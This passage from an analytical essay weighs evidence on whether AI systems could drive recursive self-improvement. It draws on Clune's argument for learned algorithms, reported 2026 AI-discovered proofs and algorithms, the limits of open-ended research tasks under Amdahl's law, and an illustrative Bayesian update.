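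Clune's main evidence is the history of computer vision. Researchers first tried to program vision systems directly. Then they designed features by hand, such as edge detectors, and let a learning algorithm decide how to combine them. From about 2012, neural networks learned the features as well and performed much better. Clune expects learning to replace hand design in the methods of machine learning too. Architecture search takes a lot of compute, he writes, but so did training deep networks in 2010.

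He also called learning as much as possible "the only approach that we are certain can work", because evolution had already produced general intelligence that way. He acknowledged that evolution took an unfathomable amount of computation. He thought his approach was more likely than hand design to reach general AI first, but he was very uncertain.

Clune's forecast for architectures has not come true for language models. In 2019 he could point to a network found by automated search that held the ImageNet record, but the leading language models still use the Transformer, which humans designed. He was writing about years and decades, so the forecast could still come true. The best evidence in his favour is DeepMind's machine-discovered rule for reinforcement learning.

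More compute helps both feature learning and the search for learning algorithms, but the search gets far less information from each unit of compute, which weakens the analogy between them. A network learning features gets information from every training example about how to adjust every weight, while a search may get only a single score for a learning algorithm from an entire training run. DeepMind's method got more information from each run, but it is only practical when the agents are small.

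Clune himself describes another obstacle, which is that a score for an ambitious goal can lead a search away from it. Rewarding engineers for heating food faster would not have produced the microwave oven, because it came from radar research. If the best learning algorithms also depend on ideas that look useless at first, searches that keep only the top scorers will tend to miss those algorithms, however much compute is used.

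### What AI proved in autumn 2026

The claim that present systems differ in kind from blind search gained a lot of support in October 2026. The computer scientist Fortnow (2026) reports in *Open No More* that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems. Several of the solutions are new algorithms. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists faster methods for multiplying integers, scheduling jobs on three machines and finding a set of numbers with a given sum, all from an unreleased OpenAI model.

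The Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, shows how quickly such results improved. Since 1965 the standard algorithm has needed about *n* log *n* steps for *n* samples. OpenAI's October algorithm needs about *n* (log *n*)<sup>1−ε</sup> steps, and *Faster Fourier Transform* (Cook, 2026) gives ε as 10<sup>−13</sup>. For a million samples, that saves about three in every ten trillion steps, ignoring constant factors.

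Seven weeks later, OpenAI proved that the true minimum is about *n* × √(log *n*) in the standard theoretical model, which counts only weighted sums of two values. Maier (2026) explains the idea behind the new algorithm in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*. The algorithm starts with a simpler relative of the Fourier transform and processes many inputs together. A polynomial of fairly low degree then predicts almost every output exactly. The positions where it fails are known in advance, so the algorithm can repair them separately.

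No search in this record could prove the other half of the result, that no such computation can do better. A program that proposes and scores algorithms may find a faster one, but no number of failed candidates can prove that none exists.

In late October, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether true-or-false values for *n* variables can satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each. Trying every combination takes 2<sup>n</sup> steps. Computer scientists widely assumed that any algorithm's running time must grow at least as fast as 2<sup>cn</sup> for some fixed *c* above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the exponent of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), which eventually falls below *cn* for any such *c*. Anthropic's model found its core algorithm with 14 million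 tokens of output and no human input, according to *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). That count may not include failed attempts. By comparison, Claude Fable 5 had a budget of 100 million tokens for each attempt at the CIFAR-10 speedrun.

These results are hard to explain as blind search or simple recombination. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for years on the unique games conjecture, wrote that OpenAI's proof of it uses "a completely new bizarre code" (quoted in Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). In November, OpenAI also proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Aaronson had expected any proof that the exponent is above 2 to be nearly as hard as proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open question in the field (Aaronson, 2026, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*).

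### Why this does not yet speed up AI

None of these algorithms makes AI systems faster to train. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm tries every combination unless the input has at least 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Fortnow (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, predicts that no version will ever beat the solvers people use now. The Fourier transform on a million samples could become at most four or five times faster, ignoring the time spent moving data, which dominates in practice. Training a language model is mostly matrix multiplication, so a practical version of the matrix multiplication algorithm would be extremely valuable, but Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results.

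Results checked in Lean are better evidence about the ability to discover algorithms than about the feedback loop in recursive self-improvement, and even that evidence comes from a field with an unusually good evaluator. Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line, either accepts a proof or rejects it. The score has no noise and measures the real task rather than a small proxy. A failed attempt uses only the model's own computation, not a training run.

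This makes a low success rate tolerable. Fortnow reports that OpenAI's model solved under 10% of the problems it was given, so it must have worked on more than 3,700. A laboratory would gladly accept one good training method for every ten ideas if it could tell which one was good, but for large models, testing the ideas is often the expensive part.

Agents working on training methods, as in the August speedrun and InnovationEval, have mostly recombined known ones. The contrast with mathematics may be smaller than it looks, because OpenAI and Anthropic used internal models for their proofs, while the agents ran on released ones. Nobody has published a test of the same model on both kinds of work.

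### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a general "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with answers that are easy to check and on open-ended tasks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they take recursive self-improvement seriously, but they object that most tests of progress towards it use only the tasks that AI does best.

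One explanation for the gap is how models are trained. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, which a program can supply for mathematics and code. Newsroom America notes that rewards are much harder to supply when success is vague or takes a long time to appear, as with choosing a new research direction. In METR's November tests, models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

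A slow open-ended part could limit how much the whole research process speeds up. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* invokes Amdahl's law, which gives the overall speedup of a program when only part of it runs faster. Suppose agents do 80% of the work on a research project 100 times as fast as before, and people do the rest at their old speed. The project then takes 0.2 + 0.8/100 = 0.208 of the original time, so it finishes 4.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents would only make it five times as fast.

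How much this matters depends on whether finding better training methods is a verifiable task. The same article says that making AI systems more efficient is verifiable and predicts quick progress on it, but expresses doubt that this would lead to broad recursive self-improvement. The returns parameter *r* measures this kind of efficiency, so a loop could run for some time on verifiable gains and slow down only when it needed a new research direction. The gap may also narrow. The researchers who ran the test on unpublished papers disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or got stuck on an early idea, and better software around the model might fix the second problem more easily than the first.

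### How far the old record should move a reader

A reader who is unsure whether blind search is a fair comparison can still estimate how much evidence it provides. Suppose the reader starts with a 50% chance that a strong self-improvement loop is possible and a 50% chance that the comparison is fair. These probabilities, like the others here, are invented for illustration.

If the comparison is fair, a record as modest as the actual one would have been unlikely in a world where a strong loop is possible (20%) and likely in a world where it is not (80%). If the comparison is unfair, blind search would probably have had modest results in both worlds (80% in each). Averaging over the two cases gives:

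- with a strong loop possible, 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5
- without one, 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8

Bayes' rule then lowers the chance of a strong loop from 50% to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.8), or about 38%. The table shows the result for other starting points:

| Chance of a strong loop beforehand | After the record, with half weight | After the record, with full weight |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14% | 6% |
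| 50% | 38% | 20% |
| 80% | 71% | 50% |

More blind searches would not change this much. If the comparison is unfair for one, it is probably unfair for all of them, so a hundred disappointing searches are not a hundred independent pieces of evidence. A reader who started with 50% confidence in a strong loop, and gave the comparison a 50% chance of being fair, would only go down to 33%, even if a strong loop made a modest record impossible whenever the comparison was fair.

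Evidence about present systems can easily outweigh an update of this size. Any finding that is 1.6 times as likely in a world with a strong loop as in a world without one would bring the reader back from 38% to 50%. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast might be such a finding, if the redacted evidence supports it. The agents' rejected papers and their failure to invent new training methods are evidence against a strong loop, and they involve the kind of system that would run it.
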